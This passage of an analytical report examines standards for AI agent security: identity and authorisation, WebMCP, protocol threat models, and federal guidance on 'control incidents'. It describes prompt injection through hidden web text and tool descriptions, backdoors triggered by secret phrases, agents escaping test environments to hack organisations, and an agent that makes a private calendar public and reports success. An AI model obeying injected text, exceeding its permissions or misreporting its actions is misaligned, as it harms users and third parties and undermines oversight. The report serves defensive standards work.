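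### What OpenID and NIST recommend

The OpenID group's 6 March 2026 reply to NIST goes further than Kasselman and colleagues on defaults. It recommends that agents have "zero standing privilege by default". An agent would start with no access, receive a narrow token when it needs to do something, and lose access when the token expires. If a system can't verify who issued a credential or runs a tool, it should refuse the connection instead of falling back on an old list of trusted names.

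The group is sceptical about asking the user to approve every action. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and people soon click "allow" without reading. The group would rather have users decide beforehand which kinds of action the agent may take and when it must stop and ask, and have the authorization system enforce those decisions. The NIST post makes the same point and compares the problem to attacks that send login notifications until a tired victim approves one.

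The group also promotes OpenID Federation, the foundation's own standard for deciding which organisations to trust, but acknowledges that the standard offers no protection against prompt injection.

NIST began its own project with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. Among other things, NIST asked how agents differ from other software and what new risks they bring to identity systems. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

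NIST has so far responded with blog posts. In the August post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. They consider consumers the harder case because a bank can't control which agent a customer uses and may not notice that it is dealing with one. They write that the "secure path" for consumers also has to be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing passwords. This is the clearest statement of the argument for defaults in any of these documents. The FIDO Alliance is working on credentials that would link an agent to its user, but Fisher and Galluzzo describe that work as still at an early stage.

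*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, continued the series on 27 October. NIST had said in the August post that this second instalment would turn from bad habits to principles for durable designs. A blog post ranks below even a NIST draft because NIST can publish it without a formal comment period. NIST also plans to release formal publications from the project, which would be a better basis for a purchasing contract.

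### WebMCP and its security section

WebMCP is a test of whether designers write protections down before a technology spreads. Brosset (2026) explains in *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps* that it lets web developers register tools on their pages for agents to use. An airline's page might offer a "search flights" tool, so an agent wouldn't have to guess which buttons to click. Microsoft and Google are developing WebMCP together in a W3C group. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data.

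On 9 February 2026, Jones (2026), who wrote the earlier threat model for AI in the browser, complained on the Security Interest Group's mailing list that WebMCP would make any browser that adopted it "a privacy / security nightmare". He quoted the entire security section of its explainer, the document that introduces the proposal. The section consisted of one sentence noting that there were security considerations "that will need to be accounted for", especially with agents, and another inviting people to help.

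Hofmann (2026), a Google engineer who works on WebMCP's security, replied within five hours. He pointed to a separate document on security and privacy that he thought described the main risks well, and offered to discuss WebMCP with Jones's group. In a parallel thread for browser developers, Chromium's *Ready for Developer Testing*, he agreed there was "a lot we have to get right here".

Hofmann was right that the work existed. Three months earlier, Huang (2025), in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, had shown how a website could hide an instruction in a tool's description. For example, the description of a supposed weather tool could include an instruction to hand over the user's location. The text that a tool returns could also contain instructions, either from the website or from someone else who can post on it. Huang, who works at Microsoft, assumed that agents can inherit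 the user's identity from the browser, have the user's payment details and see information from several websites.

Jones was right about the documents that browser makers would probably read first. The draft specification of 27 February was no fuller than the explainer. Its section on security and privacy contained only a note to the editors and a link to the separate document, as Di Maio pointed out on another W3C list. This fell short of the group's charter, which the minutes of the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group (2025) quote as asking that each specification "detail all known security and privacy implications". A linked document can explain a risk, but a browser maker could implement the specification without following any of the linked document's advice.

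Huang's assumption about identity also conflicts with what the OpenID group recommends. If the agent works inside the user's logged-in browser, a website may be unable to tell the agent from the user. The OpenID group says WebMCP keeps some of the web's risks and adds those of MCP.

WebMCP still has little formal standing. A preview from early February carried the notice "Not Ready For Implementation". The notice had gone by June, but the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* still stated that it was neither a W3C standard nor on the way to becoming one. In May, the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group (2026) planned an early review by the W3C's accessibility, privacy and security specialists and its Technical Architecture Group (TAG). TAG members discussed WebMCP with the developers on 5 August, but minutes from 20 August show that the community group was still waiting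 for TAG's response.

Notes from W3C TAG's *Incubation* suggest why that might take time. One participant, worried about privacy, predicted, "This will be exploited", but preferred to steer the project because it would probably go ahead anyway. Another thought the proposal was "very bad" and reported strong opposition from WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari.

Chrome's first preview of WebMCP had a safe default, since the feature stayed off unless someone switched it on. That protection ends when a browser enables WebMCP for everyone. The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, in notes that do not represent W3C consensus, urged people to comment before implementation makes the design "effectively permanent". The main reason to settle defaults early is that once thousands of websites depend on a permissive rule, a browser that tightens it will break them.

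### Four agent protocols compared

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP with three protocols that let agents work with one another. The researchers, from the University of New Brunswick and the payments company Mastercard, studied each protocol's design and trust assumptions and collected threats from earlier research. From this they derived twelve risks that arise in the protocols themselves, then judged how likely and how damaging each was during setup, operation and updates.

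| Protocol | Purpose | How it handles identity | Weakness in the protocol or the research on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | No mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider | An agent can run a tool from the wrong provider |
| Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google | Lets one agent give tasks to another | OAuth 2.0 and signed tokens | Earlier studies found risks in the "cards" on which agents advertise their abilities |
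| Agora | Lets agents negotiate how to communicate | Shared documents, with no central authority | Its design assumes that agents cooperate, and it has no explicit threat model |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Connects agents across different networks | Decentralised identifiers, a W3C format | Lacks testing under attack |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, so another team could score the same risks differently. Their experiment with MCP is more useful to standards writers because others can repeat it. An agent often connects to several MCP servers at once, and if two of them offer a tool with the same name, the agent's software needs a rule for choosing between them. Anbiaee and colleagues tried several realistic rules and measured how often the agent ran a tool from the wrong provider.

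This can happen because MCP doesn't require software to verify who provides a tool before running it. Developers can add the check themselves, but software that relies on the protocol's defaults won't have it. If a future version of MCP made the check mandatory, researchers could repeat the experiment to see whether the errors disappeared, which makes this threat easier to test than most in AI security standards.

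### When every check passes

Suppose the calendar agent has its own identity, a token that expires in ten minutes, and permission only to read and change one calendar. While looking up the holidays, it reads a web page with a hidden instruction to copy the week's appointments into an invitation and send it to a stranger. The calendar service accepts the agent's request because the token is valid and permission to change the calendar includes sending invitations. The log correctly records that the agent acted for the employee.

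A transaction token doesn't help either. It stops anyone from changing the details of a request after the server has approved them, but here the agent's original request was wrong. One reader commented under NIST's August post, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission."

People who favour protocol protections reasonably answer that they mainly want to limit the damage. The misled agent can't read the employee's email or use the login next week, and the company can cut it off without locking the employee out. The OpenID group adds that relying on the model's resistance alone fails too, since even a model that always resisted prompt injection would be dangerous if it had excessive permissions and credentials that nobody could audit.

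Better checks when an agent acts might reduce the remaining risk. Reddy and colleagues suggest placing a mediator between agents and tools to check whether a request matches the agent's authorization and whether it could cause irreversible harm. In the calendar example, a fixed rule against inviting people outside the company would stop the leak, but it would also stop the employee from using the agent to invite a customer to a meeting unless someone made an exception. A mediator that judged each invitation by its content would probably need its own language model, with the same weakness.

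## The view that the AI system itself can be the source of the threat

The calendar agent could leak the employee's appointments without reading a hidden instruction. Suppose the employee asks it to arrange a meeting with a customer, and it copies the whole week's diary into the invitation as a quick way to find a free hour. Nobody has attacked the system, and the agent has used only the permissions it was supposed to have.

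Most AI security documents start by assuming an attacker. NIST's attack catalogue, for example, has no class for harm that an AI system causes without an attacker, because every class requires an attacker with a goal. People who think the AI system itself can be the source of the threat want security documents to cover such harm too. An agent already has the access that an outsider would have to break in to get, so it can do similar damage on its own.

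The idea is older than the guidance that made it prominent. OWASP listed rogue agents among its agent risks in December 2025, and ETSI's ontology allows an AI system to be the threat agent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines the extreme case, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI and the results may be catastrophic. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, joint guidance published by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA in October 2026, sets a much lower threshold.

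### What counts as a control incident

The guidance defines an "SI control incident" ("SI" is the federal term for AI) as an event in which "one or more SI agents takes significant uninstructed actions". These actions must "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight".

A near-miss "did not result in an SI control incident". It nevertheless "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

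A control incident doesn't have to harm anyone outside the organisation. It can happen when an agent gets past a restriction during a closed test. The restriction doesn't have to be in writing, since the definition includes implicit policies. The employee never told the calendar agent to keep the diary private, but most employers would expect it to. It is less clear how much damage makes an action "significant". The agencies say only that severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems.

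The definition also leaves out motive. Headlines such as *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) call these agents "rogue", which suggests that they meant to disobey. An investigator using the agencies' definition only has to compare what the agent did with what its operator allowed. This is sensible because people who disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything can still agree that it sent the diary.

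### What "uninstructed" means

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A footnote excludes, for example, actions that result from an adversarial prompt injection or an intentionally backdoored model. In both cases, someone other than the operator gave an instruction.

| What the calendar agent does | Who directed it | Control incident? |
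|---|---|---|
| Sends the diary to a customer to find a free hour | Nobody | Yes, if the action is significant and breaches the employer's limits |
| Sends the diary because of hidden text on a web page | An attacker | No |
| Sends the diary because someone trained the model to do so on seeing a secret phrase | An attacker | No |
| Sends the diary because the employee asked it to, against company policy | A user acting in good faith | Unclear |

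The last row shows a gap in the drafting. If the employer is the operator, the employee is neither the operator nor an adversary, so on a literal reading the agent's action was "uninstructed" even though the agent followed the employee's instructions. The agencies presumably didn't intend this, but their list of definitions doesn't include "operator".

The exclusion of prompt injection is easier to defend. Security teams already have names for that attack and an attacker to look for, whereas a control incident should lead them to investigate the agent and its training. The footnote also rules out such actions only as the "primary cause" of a control incident, so a case in which an agent obeyed an attacker and then went well beyond the attacker's instructions might still qualify.

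The press release announcing the guidance (NSA, 2026) blurred the distinction by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under this wording, sending the diary to an attacker, the second row of the table, would count because the user didn't intend it. An escape that affected only a closed test might not count, because its impact might not be considered real-world. Anyone collecting statistics should use the definition in the guidance instead.

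### The contrast with a cybersecurity incident

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues), the third revision of NIST's incident response guide SP 800-61, gives the agency's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident. The same wording appears in US federal law. The definition covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority. It also covers actual or imminent violations of the law, security policies and procedures, or acceptable use policies.

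NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which the AI system is the source. One event can be both. If an agent under test breaks into another company's server, the tester has had a control incident and the other company has had a cybersecurity incident. Some control incidents involve no computer break-in, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it shouldn't.

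The difference is smaller than the agencies suggest. The second half of the older definition doesn't require an attacker or a damaged system. If the employer has a security policy against sending diaries to outsiders, the calendar agent's invitation arguably already counts as a cybersecurity incident. The new term mainly extends coverage to unwritten limits and focuses investigations on the agent.

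The two definitions also differ on close calls. An event that puts a system in imminent danger qualifies as a cybersecurity incident, but one that creates an imminent risk of a control incident is only a near-miss. A company that tracks both kinds of incident could therefore record the same event as a cybersecurity incident and a control near-miss.

### The ten practices

The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but say the practices "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, singles out unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Developers sometimes turn safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so the version they test can be more dangerous than the one customers get. NSA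 "strongly" encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices.

| Stage | Practices, in brief |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on the agent. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check that the monitoring works, and protect it |
| Respond | 5. Keep and study the evidence. 6. Stop the unwanted activity |
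| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agent |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly |

Under the first practice, an operator gives the agent only the access its task requires, tells it clearly what the task includes and what is off limits, and builds a way to stop it quickly. The second practice includes drills, a scale for rating incident severity, and work with independent auditors. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now each company has to devise its own scale, and outsiders can't easily compare the severity of incidents at different companies.

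According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the guidance also calls on executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after being told the risks.

A sceptic could reasonably argue that most of this is ordinary security and doesn't require a new category of threat. The agencies link many of the steps to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and ETSI also recommends limiting access to address prompt injection. Johnson reports that, according to cybersecurity experts, the companies whose agents escaped in 2026 lacked adequate technical controls and outside monitoring in their test environments. On this view, those companies needed to follow existing advice.

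The best reply is in one of the preparation steps, under which operators should expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings. A wrong setting on an ordinary server may do no harm for years if no attacker finds it, but a capable agent running on that server is likely to find it. The precautions are the same with an agent, but leaving one out is much more dangerous.

Older advice is less useful for deciding how to monitor AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October 2026 that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance, as Johnson describes it, warns against relying on AI alone. Experts interviewed by CyberScoop, which published Johnson's report, favoured a mixture of human oversight, technical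 controls and AI. That seems right, but it doesn't specify how much of the data people should review.

### How the concern reached the text

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or thousands of similar escapes might have happened. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their incidents went further than they first reported (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

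NIST had begun work on the subject before that summer. The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked it to help include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams, so NIST held a workshop on 14 May 2026. The invitation, which the Canadian privacy association PACC-CCAP reproduced in *NIST Workshop on AI Incident Management*, described AI systems as "both targets and sources of risk".

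At the workshop, NIST asked whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were any different. It proposed updating cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and producing recommendations for misuse and malfunction that concentrate on harm to national security and public safety. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026), who co-wrote SP 800-61, noted that its definition of an incident fits AI as a victim or target, and listed other roles that AI can play, such as deceiving people for an attacker.

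Speakers from outside NIST mostly called for preparation. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation by an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, warned that few organisations were ready to respond to AI failures. The firm runs exercises in which staff practise responding to invented cases. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that officials are using to decide whether a politically explosive video is fake. The case involves no attacker and no escaping agent, so it shows that "AI failure" can cover much more than control incidents.

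Saul (2026), who runs a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers with security incidents, told organisations to list the accounts and keys their AI systems use, trace where the data goes, and write down how each system fails. He also wanted them to decide in advance what they could isolate without stopping the business. A panel then discussed who should do what when an agent causes an incident. According to NIST, the panel included people from NIST, MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was a victim of one of the year's agent hacks.

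NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, on 2 November. Besides the work on information sharing and responsibilities mentioned earlier, NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, look at new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and work on monitoring and evidence collection. The October guidance, published two weeks before the report, already does some of this for developers.

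The incidents therefore didn't start NIST's work on the subject, but they probably explain the speed and focus of the text that followed. In May, NIST had two broad plans. Five months later, three agencies had published a text about agents in training and evaluation, where the summer's escapes happened. NIST has updated its attack catalogue far more slowly.

### Whether the guidance helps the people agents harm

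Ariel Parnes (2026) made the main criticism in a TechRadar opinion piece on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that NIST's playbook "leaves victims dangerously exposed".

Practice 8 of the guidance covers coordination with affected parties, and one of the preparation steps is to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. This goes further than one of the May presentations, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which described information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as formal notice to a government body. A company can do both without notifying a business that its agent broke into.

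But the criticism is largely right about whom the text serves. The guidance is addressed to the organisation running the agent and is entirely voluntary, so a victim can't use practice 8 to demand an explanation. Practice 9, on notifying government, has the same limit. A 2022 US law, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, but the rule implementing it was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The law places the duty on the organisation that suffers the incident, so a hospital that a test agent broke into might have to report it, while the guidance leaves the agent's developer free to decide.

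Practice 10, on sharing information publicly, depends on the developer's account being complete. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to add to theirs in September, so victims who relied on the first versions would have underestimated what happened. The independent auditors that the guidance recommends could help, but the developer chooses the auditor. Johnson cites critics who complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms.

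Victims of an intrusion by an AI agent can already use SP 800-61, which is for every organisation's response team, because the usual steps of closing the hole and checking the damage still apply. But they lack advice on dealing with the developer. SANS, a security training organisation, covers some of this in a short self-check. Companies can use it to see whether their response plans cover whom to call if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems, what to request, and what they owe their own customers. A page answering those questions would have made the federal guidance much more useful to third parties.

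### Proving that nobody gave the instruction

A victim would also struggle to check whether an event was a control incident. To show that an action was "uninstructed", an investigator has to rule out an attacker, which means examining everything the agent read and everything that shaped the model. A web page with a hidden instruction may have changed by the time anyone looks. The logs that Kasselman and colleagues propose wouldn't be enough to rule out an attacker, because they don't show what text the agent had just read.

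A planted backdoor is harder still to exclude, because nobody can find one by reading the model's weights. Saul advised organisations to document where "compromise hides behind 'normal' behavior", and an agent with a backdoor may look normal until a secret phrase triggers it. The SANS self-check distinguishes between proving that nobody tampered with something and finding no evidence of tampering. Most findings of "uninstructed" will probably show only that no evidence of tampering was found.

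Vague instructions can make it unclear whether an action was instructed. If an operator tells an agent to finish a task "whatever it takes" and the agent breaks into a server to do so, the break-in should count as uninstructed, because the definition refers to the action and the operator directed only the goal. An operator who wanted to avoid reporting a control incident could still argue that the instruction covered the break-in. Security Boulevard's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) makes the related point that an agent's "perfect obedience to flawed specifications" can produce failures that look just like attacks.

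Uncertainty about the cause matters little in the first hours, because the operator should stop the agent and keep the evidence whatever the cause, and practices 5 and 6 don't depend on it. It matters later, when the operator decides what to fix and whom to blame. The developer usually has the prompts, the logs and the model, and may find it less embarrassing to report an attack than to admit that its own agent did this unprompted.

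## What counts as a threat: one case under the different definitions

How a developer reports an agent's mistake depends partly on which document the developer follows. One ordinary task shows how much the definitions differ.

In a September 2025 talk, Onofri described an agent that copies Barcelona's public holidays into a work calendar. The three hypothetical variants below adapt his example to compare the definitions. In each, a software company built the agent, an employer installed it, and another company runs the language model inside it. The calendar belongs to a team, so it also shows when colleagues are away.

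- Variant A: someone has hidden text in the holiday page. The agent obeys it and sends calendar entries to a stranger.
- Variant B: nobody interferes. The agent's import tool only works with public calendars, so the agent switches the calendar from private to public, adds the holidays and reports success.
- Variant C: everything works as specified. The agent reads the calendar to avoid duplicate entries, which passes colleagues' absences to the company that runs the model. Those colleagues have never used the agent.

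Onofri also described a short script that would do the job by downloading the holidays. The script would treat hidden text like any other text, and it couldn't change a setting unless its author had programmed it to. A and B therefore depend on a language model choosing the steps. C could happen with any online calendar tool that sends data to its maker, which may be why documents about AI security barely cover it.

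### How six documents classify the case

The table gives the clause behind each answer in brackets. "Silent" marks a text that doesn't address the variant, and "Unclear" marks one that supports more than one reading. The vulnerability list is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications. All six documents are voluntary, so the last column shows whom each text addresses, not who has a legal duty.

| Document | A: hidden text | B: changed setting | C: colleagues' absences | Who would act |
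|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack catalogue, Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 (3.4) | Excluded: no attacker (Executive Summary) | Excluded: a privacy compromise needs an attacker (3.1.2) | Application designers, as advice (3.4.4) |
| OWASP Top 10 | Prompt injection (LLM01) | Excessive agency (entry of that name) | Unclear: the nearest entry is disclosure of sensitive information | Unclear: presumably the application's developer |
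| EN 304 223, ETSI | Adversarial attack (3.1), which systems shall withstand (5.1.2-2) | Unclear: perhaps a system failure (5.1.2-2) or an unnecessary permission (5.1.2-6) | Silent: operators inform only users, about their own data (5.3.1-1) | A and B: Developers and System Operators (5.1.2-2). C: nobody |
| Threat Modeling Guide, W3C | Security and privacy threat (1.4) | Security threat, "Expansion of Authority" (Appendix 2) | Privacy and socio-technical threat (1.4) | The group writing the specification, or whoever it names (Appendix 3) |
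| Agent authorisation draft, Kasselman and colleagues | "Confused deputy behavior" to look for in logs (11) | Unclear: "unexpected action sequences" (11), but choosing permissions is out of scope (10.1) | Silent: tool results normally go to the model (4) | A and B: whoever deploys the agent (11). C: nobody |
| Key practices, NIST, NSA and CISA | Excluded: an attacker gave the instruction (footnote 1) | Control incident, if significant (Definitions) | Silent: the agent did nothing uninstructed (Definitions) | B: the operator (1.1, 1.3), though it is unclear whether this includes the employer (Audience) |

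### One attack with several names

The documents agree most about A, though their different wording makes this easy to miss. ETSI's provisions don't name indirect prompt injection, but its definition of an adversarial attack covers it, because the hidden text is a "specially crafted" input meant to produce an unintended outcome. The part of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues that fits A is a recommendation to search the logs for "confused deputy" behaviour. A confused deputy is security engineers' term for a program with legitimate access that an outsider tricks into misusing it. The draft's rule that keeps credentials from the model doesn't help, because calendar entries aren't credentials.

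The NIST catalogue alone has three plausible identifiers for A: NISTAML.015 and NISTAML.039, which an earlier section compared, and NISTAML.027. The last of these covers attacks on integrity, and its examples include hijacking an agent so that it does the attacker's task as well as the user's. Onofri's diagram of an agentic browser labels prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data separately. Both labels apply to A, because the prompt injection is the cause and the leak is the result.

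The key practices exclude A, but A is still a cybersecurity incident under the older definition that the agencies quote in a footnote, because it exposes private information. An employer that followed both texts would still respond to A, although one that followed only the key practices might conclude that someone else was responsible for it.

It is harder to work out who should prevent A, because ETSI gives Developers and System Operators the same duty to make systems withstand attacks and doesn't divide the work between them. The software company could expect the employer to block risky websites, while the employer could expect the software company to sell an agent that ignores hidden text.

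ETSI's definition of a Data Custodian includes any organisation that controls the integrity of data an AI system needs to function. Read literally, this could make the public body that publishes the holiday dates a custodian for an agent it doesn't know about. ETSI probably didn't intend this, and the public body wouldn't be bound by the standard unless it claimed to follow it.

### An attack catalogue and an incident guide disagree

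The result for B is the opposite of the result for A. The NIST catalogue leaves B out because there is no attacker, while the key practices are meant for events like this. The catalogue's index entry "Misaligned Outputs" might mislead a reader looking for B, because it sounds like an agent doing something its user didn't want. But that entry is the same NISTAML.027, and its text covers only attacks.

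OWASP and the three US agencies both recognise B, but OWASP's term, "excessive agency", refers to the developer's earlier mistake, and the remedy is to reduce the agent's power. The agencies' term, "control incident", refers to something the agent did, so the operator should also investigate the agent before restarting it. An employer that treated B only as excessive agency might fix the permission without checking what else the agent had changed.

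EN 304 223 is hard to apply here. It requires systems to withstand "AI system failure", but this agent completed its task. It also limits permissions to those "required for functionality", but the software company could argue that the import tool needed a public calendar to function. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires threat modelling when a new setting is introduced or updated, but this presumably refers to the AI system's own settings, not the calendar's.

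The authorisation draft could stop B if the server that grants access asked the employee first. Kasselman and colleagues say the server "MAY" decide that a request needs explicit confirmation, in which case it "SHOULD" refuse the request or ask the user. A server that doesn't treat a sharing setting as important would let the change through without violating the draft.

Even the key practices leave some doubt. Exposing a whole team's absences to anyone on the internet seems significant, but it might not be if the exposure lasted only a minute. If the calendar had refused the change, the attempt would probably count as a near-miss. Adding a few holidays is also a much shorter task than the ones the agencies mainly had in mind, so the employer could reasonably think the text was meant for someone else.

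### When the category depends on a stranger's motive

The case becomes harder if the holiday page has a visible instruction for visitors who want automatic updates to make their calendars public, and the agent reads it and makes the calendar public.

If the page's author meant this line as honest advice, there was no attacker, so the NIST catalogue excludes the event. The event may be a control incident under the key practices, because neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent. If the author wrote the same line to expose people's calendars, the catalogue classifies the event as indirect prompt injection and the key practices no longer treat it as a control incident, even though the agent did the same thing in both cases.

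An investigator would therefore have to guess a stranger's motive before choosing a category. ETSI and the W3C avoid this problem. ETSI's requirement covers "unexpected inputs" as well as attacks, and the W3C guide includes threats from accidental and structural sources as well as adversarial ones. Their approach seems better for designing an agent, since the software company has to fix the same weakness either way, though motive matters more to an employer deciding whether to call the police.

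### A threat to people who never used the agent

Only the W3C guide clearly treats C as a threat, because its socio-technical threats can affect non-users. The guide also says in an appendix that design choices can affect privacy or society even when a product conforms to its specification. In C, the harm might be that someone at the model company, or someone who steals its records, learns that a colleague has been ill every few weeks.

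The authorisation draft treats C as part of how an agent normally works. The agent gives the model whatever context is available, including tool results. The draft (Kasselman et al.) requires that "user identity information delegated to agents" be kept from unrelated services, but this protects only the employee using the agent and not the colleagues in the calendar.

The colleagues also aren't clearly covered by either of two definitions in EN 304 223. They aren't End-users, because they don't use the agent, so nobody has to tell them where their data goes. They may not be Affected Entities either, because that definition excludes anyone "directly affected", and the colleagues arguably are. Even if they do count, ETSI only recommends helping them with security incidents, and C isn't one.

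Someone may still have a duty to the colleagues. ETSI reminds every party in its standard that they may have obligations under data protection law, and C may well fall under that law. But an engineer who used only the security documents wouldn't learn that there was anything to check.

The W3C guide, the only document that counts C as a threat, is not much help to the colleagues either. It is written for groups that develop W3C specifications, and a company's calendar agent isn't a specification, so its guidance doesn't apply directly to the employer. A group that specified how agents read web calendars could transfer the threat to employers or model companies.

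### Published mappings between the frameworks

Several bodies have published mappings from their own text to someone else's. They deal with mismatched terms in different ways.

ETSI matches the five phases of its standard to life cycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard of AI terms. The phases don't line up exactly, so secure design and secure development share a single stage. ETSI also says that Developers "can be" what the EU's AI Act calls providers, and that System Operators "can be" deployers, or providers if they change the system. This wording is sensible because the legal role depends on what a company does with a system, but it means each company has to work out its own role. ETSI gives no equivalents for its other three roles.

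ETSI also lists related documents under most of its 13 principles. OWASP's AI Exchange, a collection of guidance on AI security, appears under ten of them. The NIST catalogue appears only under the principle on evaluating threats, and ETSI cites its first finished edition, which NIST had replaced nine months before the European Standard came out. ETSI lists no documents under the principle on users and Affected Entities, the one most relevant to C. The lists apply to whole principles, so a tester who has found NISTAML.015 can't use them to find the provision on permissions.

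The mapping in the key practices is more precise, because the agencies put references to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework beside individual steps. Limiting an agent's access, for example, corresponds to PR.AA-05. Of the ten steps under the first practice, only one has no reference of any kind. That step is to give agents instructions that set out the task and its limits. The older framework may have no good equivalent, since ordinary software doesn't need to be told in plain language what is off limits. This step is probably the most useful one for B, because the employer could have told the agent not to change who can see the calendar.

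They also took care to state that control incidents and cybersecurity incidents "are not coextensive". The W3C guide is less strict about terminology. It accepts threats from any framework, even if that framework calls them something else, and advises groups to read each term as its own framework defines it. Its four responses to a threat match those of the Project Management Institute, a professional body, except that it uses "reduce" instead of "mitigate" because people often call any response a mitigation.

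Other mappings start from NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61. The Coalition for Secure AI's (2026) incident response framework for AI has one section on aligning with the guide and another on what providers and their customers are each responsible for. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, argues in its AI-IRS framework that existing guides such as SP 800-61 don't adequately cover AI systems whose reasons nobody can observe or whose abnormal behaviour nobody can control. It therefore adds two criteria, observability and controllability.

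These mappings connect phases, roles, controls and words, but none shows who has to prevent a particular attack, which the employer in the calendar case would most want to know.

### Whether the differences matter

One reply is that different jobs need different definitions. The W3C guide takes this view when it tells groups to use whichever frameworks best describe the threats that concern them. A tester needs a list of attacks to try, and a catalogue that also included every accident would be much harder to test against. An incident team needs to know whether to look for an intruder or examine the agent. This reply works well for A and B, because the documents together cover both.

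But it works only for organisations that read more than one document. A company that tested its agent against every entry in the NIST catalogue could still be unprepared for B. Japan AISI warns that organisations may not understand how far an AI incident has spread, and may then shut down far more than they need to. In B, an employer that couldn't tell which other calendars the agent had opened might switch it off for everyone.

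The differences also distort incident counts. Suppose all three variants happened at the same company in one month. Someone counting attacks with the NIST catalogue would record only A, and someone counting control incidents would record only B, so both would report one incident but mean different ones. The older cybersecurity definition would probably give a total of two, as would the scheme in slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), which groups attacks and unintentional failures, including "unauthorized decisions", under the heading "AI incident". The slides cite a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents. Comparing a total like that with a count of control incidents would not show whether AI systems had become safer or more dangerous.

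Formal reporting doesn't remove the problem, because NIST's May 2026 workshop slides limit it to "qualifying" events, and the total depends on what qualifies. There is also no settled way to look for incidents. AI 800-4, NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring AI systems after release, drew on three workshops and a literature review and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as incident monitoring (NIST, 2026).

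A single definition for every purpose would probably make the catalogue worse for testers without helping incident teams much. An easier remedy is to follow the W3C guide's rule that a group leaving a relevant issue out of scope should record where it expects the issue to be dealt with, if it knows. The agencies came close to this for A by quoting the cybersecurity definition beside their own. NIST could follow the rule for B by adding a sentence to the final version of its new attack catalogue to direct readers to the key practices. For C, the most useful reference would probably be to data protection law.

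## Who decides which threats are written down and in what words

The colleagues whose absences the calendar agent passed on could, in theory, get their problem into a standard. Any of them could post an IETF draft, answer a NIST call for comments or file a Formal Objection at the W3C. But they have probably never heard of these procedures, and nobody will pay them to spend a year on conference calls. Defenders of consensus think that open participation and the practice of answering objections still produce a fair and expert account of threats, while critics think the account reflects the views of those who can afford to take part.

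### The case for consensus

The best argument from the process's defenders is that people's reasons are supposed to count for more than how many people agree. If the IETF's chairs apply rough consensus as Resnick describes it, a company can't win a dispute by sending twenty employees to take its side. One person can also get others to consider a complaint, as Tom Jones did with his about WebMCP's security section.

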